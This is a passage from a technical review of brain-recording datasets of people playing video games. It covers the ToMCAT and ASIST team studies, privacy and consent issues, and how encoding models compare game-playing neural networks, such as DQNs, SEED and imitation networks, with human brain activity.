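The next step is to match frames to brain images. Each image from Tomov's scanner covers about 40 frames of the game, each Dresden image about 44 and each Courtois image about 90. Researchers group the frames that fall within one image, then allow for the delay of several seconds in the blood-oxygen signal. They can't do this without the log. The Courtois team lost some of its *Shinobi* game files to a programming error, and in its documentation it leaves users to decide whether to keep the brain images from those stretches.

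Head movement is harder to correct afterwards. The Dresden and Courtois scanners both divided the brain into cubes two millimetres wide, so a two-millimetre nod puts one patch of brain where its neighbour was. Courtois NeuroMod gave each volunteer a foam headcase, milled from a 3D scan of their head to fit inside the scanner's receiver. Haberland and colleagues relied on practice in the mock scanner and on software correction. They estimated how far each head had shifted and turned, removed the parts of the signal that varied with those movements, and didn't have to exclude anyone.

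This correction is risky when people are playing games. If a player flinches whenever Mario dies, removing any signal that varies with the flinch also removes part of the brain's response to dying. A foam case avoids some of that loss by reducing the movement.

### People playing together

The existing dataset closest to the proposed one is ToMCAT (Theory of Mind-based Cognitive Architecture for Teams), and much of it is already public. *The ToMCAT Dataset* (Pyarelal, Duong and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings of 40 teams of three at the University of Arizona. The teams played a modified version of Minecraft in which they searched a collapsed building for victims, treated them and moved them to safe areas for points.

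Each player wore a cap with EEG electrodes, which took 500 readings a second, and fNIRS sensors, which took about ten. Other equipment tracked heartbeat, sweat on the palm and gaze. Microphones and cameras recorded voices and faces, and the game logged its state and events in detail. The fNIRS sensors sat mostly over the frontal lobe, where earlier studies had found that people's brain activity synchronises when they coordinate well, so the dataset has almost no blood-oxygen readings from the rest of the brain.

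A group session took three hours and began with simple tasks meant to help interpret the missions. The players sat still for five minutes, tapped their fingers in time with one another, and rated emotional pictures first alone and then as a group. They played on-screen ping-pong against one another and then as a team against a computer. They then completed a 20-minute tutorial and two rescue missions, each with two minutes of planning and 15 minutes of rescue. Some teams also had an AI adviser designed to improve their communication.

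The two missions took 34 minutes of a three-hour visit. Pyarelal and colleagues had usable fNIRS data from 36 teams in the first mission and 27 in the second. Even if every cap on those teams had worked, the recordings would total about 54 hours of play across all players, with no player contributing much more than half an hour.

Most of the gaps have mundane causes. On 147 of the 1,014 occasions when a participant should have been doing a task, an experimenter filled in, usually without a cap. Some people took their caps off because they hurt. One station had no EEG for seven sessions while its amplifier was being repaired, and the fNIRS software kept crashing on an iMac. Two months into the study, the team dropped 11 of the 32 electrodes because they took too long to set up. A project that aims to record ten hours from each player would run into all of these problems many times.

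Pyarelal and colleagues argue that brain signals bring researchers closer to the "ground truth" about what a player thinks and feels, but their first tests gave this little support. They trained neural networks to predict from brain activity how pleasant a player had rated a picture on a five-point scale. The best fNIRS network was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a simple baseline, and EEG did no better. They suspect that the caps sat over slightly different brain regions on different heads.

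Pyarelal and colleagues also tested whether teams whose brain signals rose and fell together scored higher. Depending on the task and sensor, these teams scored higher or lower. On average, the similarity measured at a sensor explained less than a tenth of the differences in score. Pyarelal and colleagues present this analysis as exploratory, and it needs a fresh test. They removed three sessions as noise because the players' signals were strongly correlated but their scores were extremely low, and those sessions would count against the idea that teams with similar signals score higher. The methods were basic, so the recordings may still contain useful information, but a brain recording doesn't necessarily reveal a teammate's state of mind.

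The rescue missions came from a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it for four years to develop AI that could work out a team's goals and give useful advice. Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) reports that the programme produced data from 1,160 Minecraft games, and calls this the largest public dataset on teams of people and AI. Testing began in 2020, when the pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions, so the researchers recruited players through online Minecraft competitions. The ASU Library Research Data Repository lists datasets from the programme's second, third and fourth studies.

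ASIST recorded behaviour but no brain activity. ToMCAT recorded brain activity during the same missions as ASIST's third study, so researchers can check whether people wearing brain-recording caps play like people who aren't. Without making any new recordings, they could also train a model on the ASIST logs to predict a player's next move, then test whether adding the ToMCAT brain recordings improves the prediction.

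Few other recordings of teams are available. For *Capturing Team Cognition* (2026), Micek, Warnke and colleagues searched for open EEG datasets in which three or more people worked together and found four. One was ToMCAT, and in the other three, 18 teams steered a spaceship in virtual reality, 44 teams worked on problems such as Sudoku, and three jazz musicians improvised.

Micek and colleagues added 12 teams of their own. The 44 participants, in the United States and Germany, spent an hour designing a virtual escape room over a video call. This dataset is limited because the teams designed a game rather than playing one, and each headset had only eight electrodes. But the software kept the recordings synchronized across the Atlantic, which shows that players don't need to be in the same building. All five datasets involve cooperation because it was a search criterion, so they offer little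 for studying bluffing or betrayal.

### What a new dataset would need

The proposal is to record each person for ten hours or more, and the Courtois results give some support for that figure. Bellec (2023) reported in a talk on the project that models of one person's brain activity improve as the amount of data increases to ten hours, and that more complex models would probably benefit from much more. Of the datasets above, only the Courtois ones reach ten hours per person.

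Ten hours of play is much harder to schedule for social games. At ToMCAT's rate of 34 minutes of missions per visit, it would take 18 visits, and the same three people would have to be free for every one. It would be easier to record one player at a time and let that person play online with a changing pool of others who wear no sensors, but researchers would then have brain data from only one side of each exchange.

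The choice of recording method depends on how the players communicate. Talking moves the head and jaw, which degrades both fMRI and EEG recordings, and a scanner is too loud for easy conversation. fMRI suits slow games in which a player communicates by choosing an option. The other players can sit outside the scanner and connect over a network. Diplomacy is awkward to play in a scanner because it is hard to type negotiation messages with a button box. Caps suit teams that need to talk, if the regions of interest lie near the surface and the sensors cover them. Patients with implanted electrodes could add to such a dataset but not supply most of it.

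One answer is to use two methods on the same game, with some people in a scanner and others in caps. Everyone should also do a few short standard tasks, so that researchers can find the same brain regions in each person. The Courtois volunteers repeated a set of such tasks 15 times. In one, which tests something close to theory of mind, the volunteer watches circles, squares and triangles move for 20 seconds and judges whether the shapes seem to be reacting to one another's thoughts and feelings. If the regions that respond to this task also respond when a Hanabi partner misreads a clue, researchers have more reason to think the player is reasoning about the partner, not just surprised.

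Event labels will take more work than they did for Mario, because a console's memory records a lost life but no game records when a player begins to distrust an ally. Pyarelal and colleagues say they couldn't label everything of interest in their data and hope other researchers will add labels over time. Micek and colleagues counted words from a dictionary of teamwork terms in the transcripts, which is quick but crude.

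Software can still identify some social events from a good log. Suppose one Minecraft player moves a tool while another is in the next room. If the log records what each player could see, software can work out that the second player now has a false belief about where the tool is, and mark the period until they find out. Intentions are harder to identify. Researchers could pause the game now and then to ask what a player plans to do, but the question may change the plan, so it would be better to ask in only some rounds and compare those with the rest.

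Whether other researchers can use the data depends on shared formats. Tomov's recordings, the Courtois sets and the Copenhagen pilot all follow the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), a set of rules for naming files and describing their contents. In the Courtois version, a table beside each brain recording lists when each attempt at a level began and how long it lasted. ToMCAT instead uses a database, with about 980 million rows according to Pyarelal and colleagues. Both ToMCAT and Micek's project used Lab Streaming Layer, free software that puts readings from many devices on a common clock.

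For caps, the files also need to give each sensor's position on the head. *Towards fNIRS foundation models* (2026) combines 67 public fNIRS datasets, with their sensor positions in a standard brain coordinate system. In 2023, Pyarelal and colleagues could call their dataset the largest open fNIRS dataset, but a new dataset would now be most useful if it could be added to a collection like this.

### Consent, privacy and the law

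Removing names isn't enough to make such data anonymous. An MRI scan of the head shows the face, so the Courtois team blanks out the face, teeth and ears before release. But the project has only six volunteers, and its public documents give each one's sex and native language. A friend who knew that someone had taken part could probably work out which recordings were theirs, and any project that makes long recordings of a few people has the same problem.

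Recordings of social games also include voices, faces and private messages, often from several people at once. The ToMCAT participants agreed to public release of their voices, but the team considered the audio too sensitive and withheld it, along with the pictures of faces. Other researchers can send their analysis code to the team, which will run it on its own computers and return the results. Micek and colleagues also withheld audio and video but released transcripts after checking them for identifying details. These transcripts leave out tone of voice, which researchers studying deception would want. Less information has to be withheld from games played through typed text, since researchers can remove a name from a message more easily than they can disguise a voice.

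Public release is also hard to undo. Micek and colleagues told participants beforehand that nobody could withdraw their data after publication. This warning was honest, but people can't know what future methods might extract from a recording of their brain. A compromise is to delay publication so that players have time to change their minds, and to keep the most sensitive data under controlled access. Boyle and colleagues make data from four of their six volunteers free for any use and require researchers to register for the full set.

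The licence matters especially if the aim is to train AI. The licence for the four Courtois volunteers whose data are unrestricted lets companies train commercial models on the data without asking, while ToMCAT's licence forbids commercial use. A consent form for the proposed dataset should therefore ask about AI training separately, since a volunteer may be happy to help neuroscience but object to a company building a product from their brain activity.

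Privacy law gives players partial and uneven protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets stricter conditions for health data and lets people withdraw consent. It doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but ten hours of one person's brain activity may not count as anonymous. In the United States, Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's law applies to businesses, so it could cover a company that recorded players there but not a public university doing the same experiment. At a university, players rely mainly on the ethics board and the consent form for protection. The Arizona board judged the risks of ToMCAT to be minimal, and the team did no formal analysis of the effects on participants' privacy. That may be reasonable for half an hour of rescuing victims in Minecraft, but it would be harder to defend for ten hours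 of recordings collected to learn when a person lies.

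## How is a network's activity compared with a brain's?

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the activity of an artificial network given the same input. Researchers fit it on part of a recording and test it on the rest. According to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025), if the predictions are better than chance in some part of the brain, that part contains some of the information in the network's activity.

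### From game frames to predicted brain activity

In the Dresden study of Atari players, for example, Haberland and colleagues fed the frames each person had seen to a DQN already trained on the same game. The moves the network selected had no effect, because the player's button presses had already determined what happened next.

This gives every unit in the network a value at every moment. Researchers often arrange each layer's values in a separate table, with a row for each moment and a column for each unit. The DQN's first layer has 12,800 units and its fourth has 512. After dropping units that never became active, Haberland and colleagues had about 10,000 columns for the first layer and 500 for the fourth.

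The table then has to match the scanner's timing. Each brain image spans dozens of frames, so the researchers reduced the table to one row per image. To allow for the delay in the blood response, they also passed each column through a standard curve that describes how blood oxygen rises and falls after a burst of neural activity. Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead include several copies of each column at different delays, and the regression fits a weight for each copy. To predict the image at 30 seconds, for example, the regression might use the network's activity at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. This allows for differences in timing between brain regions, but using five delays produces five times as many columns.

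The regression predicts the activity of one voxel at a time, where a voxel is one of the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. It gives each column a weight and adds up the weighted values. But there are too many columns for the number of images. Four seven-minute Dresden sessions yield about 1,700 images, so a regression with 10,000 columns can usually fit the training data and its noise perfectly in infinitely many ways. Most of those solutions predict new data badly.

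Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights:

$$\hat b = \arg\min_b\left(\|y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\|b\|^2\right) = (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here *X* is the table of network activity, *y* the voxel's measured activity, *b* the list of weights and *I* the identity matrix. The first term in the brackets is the total squared error, and the second is λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

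With a single column, the formula reduces to Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + λ). If Σ*xy* is 30 and Σ*x*² is 60, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty and 0.25 when λ is 60. The regression fits noise if λ is too low and shrinks real effects too much if λ is too high, so researchers try many values on part of the training data and keep the one that predicts best.

Haberland and colleagues used a related method, the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. Ridge is more common, partly because it needs little computation. A typical scan has about 100,000 voxels, but the slowest step of the calculation depends only on *X*, so a computer can do it once for all of them.

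A more flexible regression might predict brain activity better, but the result would be harder to interpret. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that the content of a picture can be extracted from its pixels, even though the pixels don't represent that content explicitly. A flexible enough regression could learn to recognise an enemy from the raw pixels, and its predictions would then be wrongly attributed to the pixels themselves. A linear regression can only use information that can be extracted with a weighted sum of the layer's activity.

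### Scoring the prediction

The researchers apply the weights to a session that they left out of the fitting, then compare the predicted activity ŷ with the measured activity *y*. The two usual scores are the correlation *r* and the coefficient of determination *R*²:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2\,\sum_i(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y})^2}} \qquad R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

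The correlation, *r*, measures whether the predicted and measured activity rise and fall together, regardless of scale. *R*² compares the prediction's errors with the errors from always guessing the voxel's average. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average. Suppose a voxel's activity is −1, 1, −1, 1 and the prediction is −3, 3, −3, 3. The timing is perfect, so *r* is 1, but the errors are so large that *R*² is −3.

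People often square *r* to get the share of variance explained, which makes an *r* of 0.10 worth 1%. This is really a best case. From a formula in Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, when the prediction has the right average,

$$R^2 = 2r\gamma-\gamma^2$$

where γ is the size of the prediction's fluctuations relative to the voxel's. With *r* at 0.10, *R*² peaks at 0.01 when γ is also 0.10. If the prediction fluctuates as much as the voxel does, *R*² is −0.80.

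### How good could the score have been?

Explaining 1% of the variance may be better than it sounds, because no model could explain all of it. Breathing, shifting attention and scanner noise all affect the measurement, so the same picture shown twice produces two different responses. An encoding model makes the same prediction both times, so it can only predict the part of the response that repeats. The noise ceiling is the score a model would get if it predicted that part perfectly.

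If a quarter of a voxel's variance is repeatable, the ceiling is 0.25 for *R*² and 0.50 for *r*, so a model with an *r* of 0.10 explains 4% of the repeatable variance. In a noisier voxel where only 1.5% of the variance is repeatable, the ceiling for *r* is about 0.12, and a model with the same *r* of 0.10 explains two thirds of the repeatable variance.

Estimating the ceiling normally requires repeated measurements. The recordings in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) include three responses to each picture, and the variation among them is used to estimate the noise. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) instead divides 20 runs into two random halves, measures how well the halves agree, and corrects for the smaller amount of data in each half.

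Games don't provide such repetitions. Players of *Bait* diverged within a few actions, and a person's second attempt at a level doesn't repeat the first, because they now know more about the rules. *Reason to Play* therefore reports no ceiling for its game recordings. It notes that its correlations, which reach about 0.10, are in the range of those in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024), where people listened to stories. So the scores aren't unusually low for this kind of work, but the ceilings may have been quite different, since everyone in the other study heard the same stories.

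Scores from different brain regions are hard to compare without an estimate of the ceiling. A network might score 0.10 in visual cortex and 0.04 in frontal cortex only because the scanner gets a cleaner signal from visual cortex. Comparing two networks is safer if researchers test both on the same voxels in the same recordings, because the ceiling is then the same for both.

*Reason to Play* suggests several ways to obtain a ceiling in future experiments. Players could repeat a level after mastering it, although the result would apply to practised play and not to learning. They could watch a recording of their own game, which repeats the images but involves no choices. Or designers could build levels from long corridors joined at junctions, so that players do nearly the same thing in the corridors and make real decisions only at the junctions. The last idea is the most promising for a new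 dataset because it leaves the game playable, but the ceiling would be estimated from the corridors, where players have the least to think about.

Chance level is easier to establish. Oota and colleagues cut their predictions into blocks of ten images, shuffled the blocks 5,000 times and scored each shuffled version. They moved whole blocks because successive brain images resemble one another, and shuffling single images would have made chance look too low. Scoring above chance doesn't show that the predictions are good, however, since even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

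### Dividing the credit

Different sets of features often predict the same activity. When a player makes Mario jump, the picture changes and a finger moves, so a network's activity and the log of button presses may both predict the same voxel. Variance partitioning divides the credit by fitting one regression on set A, one on set B and one on both:

$$\text{unique}_A=R^2_{AB}-R^2_B \qquad \text{shared}=R^2_A+R^2_B-R^2_{AB}$$

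Suppose the network alone explains 4% of the variance, the button presses alone explain 3%, and the two together explain 5%. The network's unique share is then 2 points, the buttons' is 1 point, and they share the other 2. We couldn't work this out from the separate scores of 4% and 3%. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* (2015) explains that the weaker model may predict only what the stronger one already predicts, or it may explain something the stronger one misses.

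A unique share can come out negative, which makes no sense as an amount of variance. Adding columns to an ordinary regression can't worsen its fit to the training data, but it can worsen predictions of new data, because the regression gives some weight to coincidences in the training runs. If the buttons alone explain 3% of the variance in a new run and the combined model explains 2.8%, the network's unique share is −0.2 percentage points. The network's contribution, if any, was too small to make up for the extra noise.

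Banded ridge regression reduces the problem by giving each set of features its own λ, which can shrink the weights of a useless set almost to zero. Another response is to set negative *R*² values to zero, as in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2026). This makes charts easier to read but inflates averages, because it removes the negative scores and keeps those that are positive by chance.

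Oota and colleagues found a negative share in a real game dataset. They gave an AI model game frames with a prompt asking for either the next action or a step-by-step analysis. In a model trained to operate software, the analysis prompt had a unique share of −8.2%. The percentages need some caution because the three parts look like pieces of a correlation, which doesn't divide up the way variance does. The parts add up to 0.051, close to the model's reported correlations of about 0.05. If 0.051 were an *R*², *r* would be about 0.23.

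### Comparing patterns without a regression

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain without fitting weights. Researchers choose a set of situations and measure how much the brain's activity differs between each pair. A hundred game screens, for example, give 4,950 pairs. Researchers do the same for a layer of the network, then correlate the two lists of differences. The correlation is high if screens that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network, whichever units or voxels are involved.

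In the simplest version, every unit counts equally, so a layer that holds the relevant information in a few units may score badly. The method also has its own noise ceiling, which *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* (2021) estimates by correlating each person's differences with the group average. Including that person in the average gives an upper bound, and leaving them out gives a lower one. The estimate works only if everyone faces the same situations, which is again a problem in games.

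Researchers can also use the method to compare networks with each other. A reviewer of *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (2025), a study of the Courtois Mario recordings, suggested this because several networks had predicted brain activity about equally well. The networks might have learned similar representations, or the regression might have had enough predictors to fit the brain activity whichever network it used.

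### What each control is for

A score above chance can arise for uninteresting reasons, and the main controls each address one of them.

| Control | What researchers do | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Repeat the analysis with a network of the same shape but random weights | Crediting training for a score that comes from the picture and the network's layout |
| Shuffled playthroughs | Scramble the order of the network's activity within an attempt, level or game | Crediting the network with following events when it only separates one game or level from another |
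| Equal numbers of features | Compress all layers to the same number of columns | Rewarding a layer for its size |
| Button presses as nuisance variables | Add the presses to the regression as a separate set | Mistaking finger movements for a decision |
| Whole runs held out | Test on a separate stretch of scanning | Rewarding predictions that only work because neighbouring images are alike |
| Unseen levels | Test on levels absent from the training data | Relying on quirks of particular levels |

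An untrained network is a stricter baseline than chance. Its random weights distort the image but preserve information about it, so an enemy's arrival still changes the values in each layer, and a regression can use that change to predict brain activity. In the Mario study, an untrained network explained 6 or 7% of the variance, most of what the trained networks explained.

A shuffle is a stricter control when it covers a shorter stretch of play. Shuffling across a whole game breaks the link between the network's activity and the level on the screen, so a network can score above that control just by distinguishing levels. Shuffling within a single attempt keeps that link and scrambles only the order of events.

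*Reason to Play* equalised the number of features using principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few combinations that preserve most of their variation. Oota and colleagues repeated their comparison with 8, 64 and 1,024 features. Compression may discard a small but important signal.

Button presses are the hardest to handle. Oota and colleagues left them out of the regression and acknowledge that they can't rule out a contribution from finger movements. *Reason to Play* included them, along with the game, the level and the time elapsed. But a decision to jump comes less than a second before the button press, and fMRI blurs the two together. If the regression attributes their shared activity to the press, it understates how well a network that represents the decision matches the brain.

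Holding out whole runs matters because the blood response lasts several seconds and the scanner's signal drifts slowly. If test images were scattered among training images, a regression could score well by predicting responses close to those recorded for neighbouring images. Trying every layer and reporting the best one can also inflate scores. Oota and colleagues chose their best layer using the same held-out scores they reported, and they note that this makes the scores slightly too high. Choosing the layer using only the training runs would avoid this problem.

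Predicting brain activity on unseen levels tests the regression as well as the network. *Reason to Play* fits its regression on six levels of each game and predicts activity on the other three. In the Mario study, even the untrained network did worse on two withheld levels, although it couldn't have memorised the others because it had never learned from any level. One reviewer thought the regression had fitted the training levels too closely, while another suspected that the withheld levels were unusual, and two levels are too few to settle the question. A trained network's drop on new levels is therefore evidence against its representation only if it is larger than the untrained network's.

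### What a good score cannot show

A network could pass all these controls and still work differently from the brain. For example, activity in a brain region and in a layer of a DQN might both track how soon Mario will reach a pit. The player may remember the pit from an earlier attempt, while the network works this out from the last four frames. An encoding model would still give the network a high score, because the regression tests what information is present, not how the brain or the network obtained it.

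The network and the brain may not even carry the same information. In a tutorial example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues' 2025 paper, labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as motion. Certain objects tend to move in certain ways, so the labels carried information about motion. When the researchers added motion features to the regression, the labels predicted activity only in areas that respond to object categories. In a game, too, a good prediction score could be due to a feature that nobody thought to include.

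The network and the player are also doing different things when their activity is recorded. A reviewer of the Mario study noted that the players were still learning, while the networks' weights were presumably frozen. In *Reason to Play*, the researchers recorded the language models' activity before the models had produced any reasoning or chosen a move, so they conclude that their scores concern how the models represent the state of the game, not how they plan.

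To find out whether a network computes as the brain does, researchers need situations in which different methods would produce different activity. For example, they could move a pit in the level between attempts. A player relying on memory would at first expect the pit in its old place, while a network relying on the current frames would not. If the player's brain activity briefly tracked the old position while the network's activity tracked the new one, the two would be using different methods, even if the network had predicted brain activity well on the original level.

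## Do networks trained by reinforcement learning resemble the brain at play?

A network that learns a video game by reinforcement learning does roughly the same job as the player, turning a stream of pictures into button presses that earn points. If doing that job shapes the representation, such a network should predict the player's brain activity better than a network trained only to recognise objects. The best-controlled study so far found only a slight advantage, and found that a network with random weights did nearly as well.

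The earlier results looked more promising. When Mineault and colleagues proposed recording brains during complex games, they cited three studies that scanned people playing Atari games, a ninja game and a driving simulator.

### Atari games

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations* (2021), Cross, Cockburn and colleagues scanned six people for four and a half hours each while they played *Pong*, *Enduro* and *Space Invaders*. The researchers trained a separate deep Q-network (DQN) on each game, without any data from people, and then fed each network the frames the players had seen in that game.

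When a player steered left, the DQN on average gave "left" a higher value than "right", and the reverse held when the player steered right. A simple classifier could also identify which way the player was moving from the DQN's inner layers, with an accuracy of 84% in *Enduro*, 75% in *Pong* and 68% in *Space Invaders*, compared with 50% for guessing.

The DQN predicted brain activity best along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from the visual cortex at the back of the head up into the parietal lobe and helps people use what they see to guide movement. It also predicted activity in the premotor and motor cortex, which prepare and produce movements. Its predictions were less accurate along the ventral visual stream, which runs down into the temporal lobe and helps people recognise objects. This makes sense, because a *Pong* player already knows what a paddle is and has to work out where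 to move it.

Cross and colleagues compared the DQN with four alternatives: a record of the player's hand movements, a compressed version of the pixels, a DQN trained on one of the other games, and a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures without any information about actions or rewards. The DQN trained on the game being played did best in all three games for five of the six players. They didn't test an untrained network, which later work suggests was an important omission.

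*Pong* is simple enough to show what the network and the brain had in common. Six numbers describe almost everything that matters in the game: the position of each paddle, and the ball's position and velocity in two directions. The researchers labelled these in every frame and used representational similarity analysis to test which representations tracked them. The correlation with the labels was 0.06 for the raw pixels, 0.53 for the DQN's third layer and 0.55 for its fourth. Activity in the visual, parietal and motor areas of all six players also tracked the labels. So part of the resemblance is that both the DQN and the players keep track of the ball, which anything that plays *Pong* well has to do, however it works inside.

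*Enduro* is more revealing because its scenery passes through sun, snow, fog and night, which changes most of the pixels but not how to steer. The DQN's third layer contains 64 filters, each of which detects one visual feature across the screen. A filter that picked out cars and the edges of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in every player, while one that picked out the score display was among the worst in five of the six. The filters that best predicted activity in parietal areas tended to be less sensitive to the weather than those that best predicted activity in early visual areas, as if the brain discards irrelevant detail between seeing and acting. The DQN does this less thoroughly, since most of its filters still carried some information about the weather, and a DQN can play badly if the contrast of the picture changes.

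Only one of the brain analyses used the DQN's Q-values, the part of the network most specific to RL. The value of the chosen move correlated with activity in premotor or nearby motor areas in all six players in *Enduro*, five in *Pong* and three in *Space Invaders*. Cross and colleagues conclude that these areas compute the value of actions. But they measured how much better the chosen move was than the average move. That difference is largest when a mistake would badly hurt the player's score, so urgency or closer attention could produce a similar pattern.

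The DQN and the players also differed in skill. According to the supplement to Cross and colleagues, the DQN beat the computer opponent in *Pong* by an average of 17 points, while the players roughly tied with it, although time limits cut some of the players' games short.

### A network for each player

Cross and colleagues compared everyone with the same DQN, although people play differently. In *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain dynamics* (2026, first released in 2023), Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues tested whether a network that plays like a particular person predicts that person's brain activity better. They used about 25 hours of recordings from the four Courtois volunteers who played *Shinobi III*. One player rushed at enemies with jump kicks, while another walked and threw fireballs from a distance.

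For each player, the researchers trained a network to predict from the picture which buttons that player would press. This is imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy someone's choices instead of being trained to maximise reward. Each network included a long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that carries information forward from earlier frames.

The networks predicted their own player's button presses 62 to 68% of the time, compared with about 35% for networks trained on another player. That 35% is a fairer baseline than the 0.8% Kemtur and colleagues give as chance, which treats all 128 combinations of the seven buttons as equally likely. Running right was the most common action, so a program that always guessed it would do much better than 0.8%.

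The researchers then divided the brain into 444 regions and compared each player's own network with the most similar network from another player. The player's own network predicted activity better in 6%, 26%, 35% or 37% of regions, depending on the player. It also predicted activity better than an untrained network in about 40% of regions, and better than the raw pixels and the button presses in about 85%. It explained 35% of the variance in the best-predicted region.

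Playing style may be only part of the reason. Someone who attacks from a distance sees different screens from someone who rushes in, and each network had trained on its own player's screens, so it may have predicted brain activity better partly because the images were familiar. The improvement was also mostly in areas for vision, touch and movement, not in the frontal and parietal areas involved in planning, where Kemtur and colleagues had expected it. They suggest that long practice had made playing automatic. If so, researchers who want to record deliberate choices shouldn't let people practise a game until it becomes routine.

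### Driving a virtual taxi

In the driving study, *Modeling navigation representations during naturalistic driving*, Zhang (2021) had people in a scanner work as taxi drivers in a virtual city, using a steering wheel and pedals. The thesis has less to do with RL than the Atari study does. It mainly uses more than 20,000 features, in 33 groups, that describe things such as the driver's progress along the route. Its most useful finding for a study of games is that the brain's responses to different kinds of object shifted between driving and passively watching films. Recordings of people watching someone else play therefore can't fully replace recordings of players.

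Later work from the same laboratory extended the map. *The cortical navigation network is organized into distributed functional gradients* describes 110 to 180 minutes of recordings from each of six drivers. In *A map of the cortical functional network mediating naturalistic navigation*, Zhang, Meschke and Gallant (2025) identify 11 cortical regions that turn what a driver sees into decisions and then into actions.

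Strong, Stocking and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating human driver models using neuroimaging*, used the same kind of taxi task to compare three models of how people follow another car. Two of the models only react to the current situation, such as the speed of the car and the gap ahead. The other, called model predictive control, plans. At each moment it searches for the series of accelerations that would have the lowest total cost over a short period ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The cost at each step is

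$$c=\max(0,\ d_{\text{safe}}-\Delta y)^2+\theta_1(v-v^*)^2+\theta_2u^2$$

where Δ*y* is the gap to the car ahead, *d*<sub>safe</sub> the smallest comfortable gap, *v* the current speed, *v*\* the driver's preferred speed and *u* the acceleration. The cost rises when the driver gets too close, travels at the wrong speed, or brakes or accelerates hard. The weights θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> set how much speed and smoothness matter.

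The planning model and the better reactive model predicted behaviour about equally well. Over four-second stretches, their average squared errors in position were 13.2 and 13.9 for one driver, and 43.8 and 43.3 for the other. But the planning model explained more of the brain activity, especially in areas that help control eye movements and prepare actions.

The case for recording brain activity depends on results like this, in which brain data distinguished two models that behaviour could not. But the evidence comes from only two people. The planning model also supplied many more features to the regression, including its forecast for every step ahead, which may explain some of its advantage. Strong and colleagues tested on held-out data and penalised large weights, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

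### Does a more skilled network match the brain better?

DQNs have improved a lot since the version Cross and colleagues used. Haberland and colleagues used their Dresden recordings to compare three versions: an ordinary DQN as the baseline, Ape-X and SEED. Ape-X learns from many copies of the game at once and concentrates on the most informative moments. SEED does this on a much larger scale and adds an LSTM.

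| | Frames of training | *Breakout* score | *Space Invaders* score | *Enduro* score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline DQN | 60 million | 43 | 761 | 373 |
| Ape-X | 800 million | 470 | 2,571 | 500 (the maximum) |
| SEED | 40 billion | 768 | 3,627 | 500 (the maximum) |
| The players | | 70 | 1,347 | 313 |

Ape-X predicted brain activity about as well as the baseline did, even though it scored eleven times as high in *Breakout*, which suggests that skill was not what mattered. SEED predicted activity better than both in every region the researchers examined, from early visual cortex to the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people hold information in mind. Its lead was largest in the posterior parietal cortex, where the dorsal stream ends, and in the premotor cortex. The early layers of all three networks did about equally well, and most of SEED's lead came from the layer just after the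 LSTM.

SEED's lead was very consistent across players. Haberland and colleagues report a partial η² of 0.88 for the choice of network. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and compares the differences between networks with how much those differences vary from player to player. Even a tiny lead would give a value this high if nearly every player showed it, so 0.88 doesn't mean that the lead was large.

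In an earlier study of 23 other people, *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2025), the same researchers tested how well the three networks predicted button presses. In *Enduro*, the correlation between predicted and actual presses was 0.30 for the baseline, 0.35 for Ape-X and 0.48 for SEED. SEED also did best in *Breakout* (0.33) and *Space Invaders* (0.28), and Ape-X beat the baseline in two of the three games. So a network can get better at predicting what people do without getting noticeably better at predicting their brain activity.

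Haberland and colleagues also looked at which layer of SEED best predicted each voxel. In early visual cortex this was usually an early layer, while later layers did best more often in parietal, premotor and prefrontal areas. This resembles the order in which the dorsal stream processes information, from seeing to acting. The parallel is incomplete, because the primary motor cortex also tended to match the early layers, although it sends commands to the muscles at the end of the path from eye to hand. SEED's three earliest layers also showed no order within the visual cortex.

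SEED's advantage may not come from its memory, because SEED also differs from the baseline in other ways. It trained on nearly 700 times as many frames, it has an extra layer, and it receives the reward as an input, which might help a regression predict the brain's response to scoring. Haberland and colleagues think the amount of training matters less, because they trained the other two networks until their scores stopped improving. A cleaner test of memory would remove the LSTM from SEED and change nothing else.

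### The same network with different training

The Mario study was designed to avoid this kind of problem. Paugam and colleagues (2026), in *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding*, used the Courtois Mario recordings. They gave their networks the same layers, with about 620,000 weights, and the same Mario frames. Only the training goal differed:

- The RL network received rewards for moving right and scoring, and penalties for taking time and losing a life.
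- The imitation networks, one for each player, learned to predict that player's button presses.
- The vision network learned to reproduce the activity of ResNet, a much larger network trained to name objects in photographs.
- The untrained network kept its random weights.

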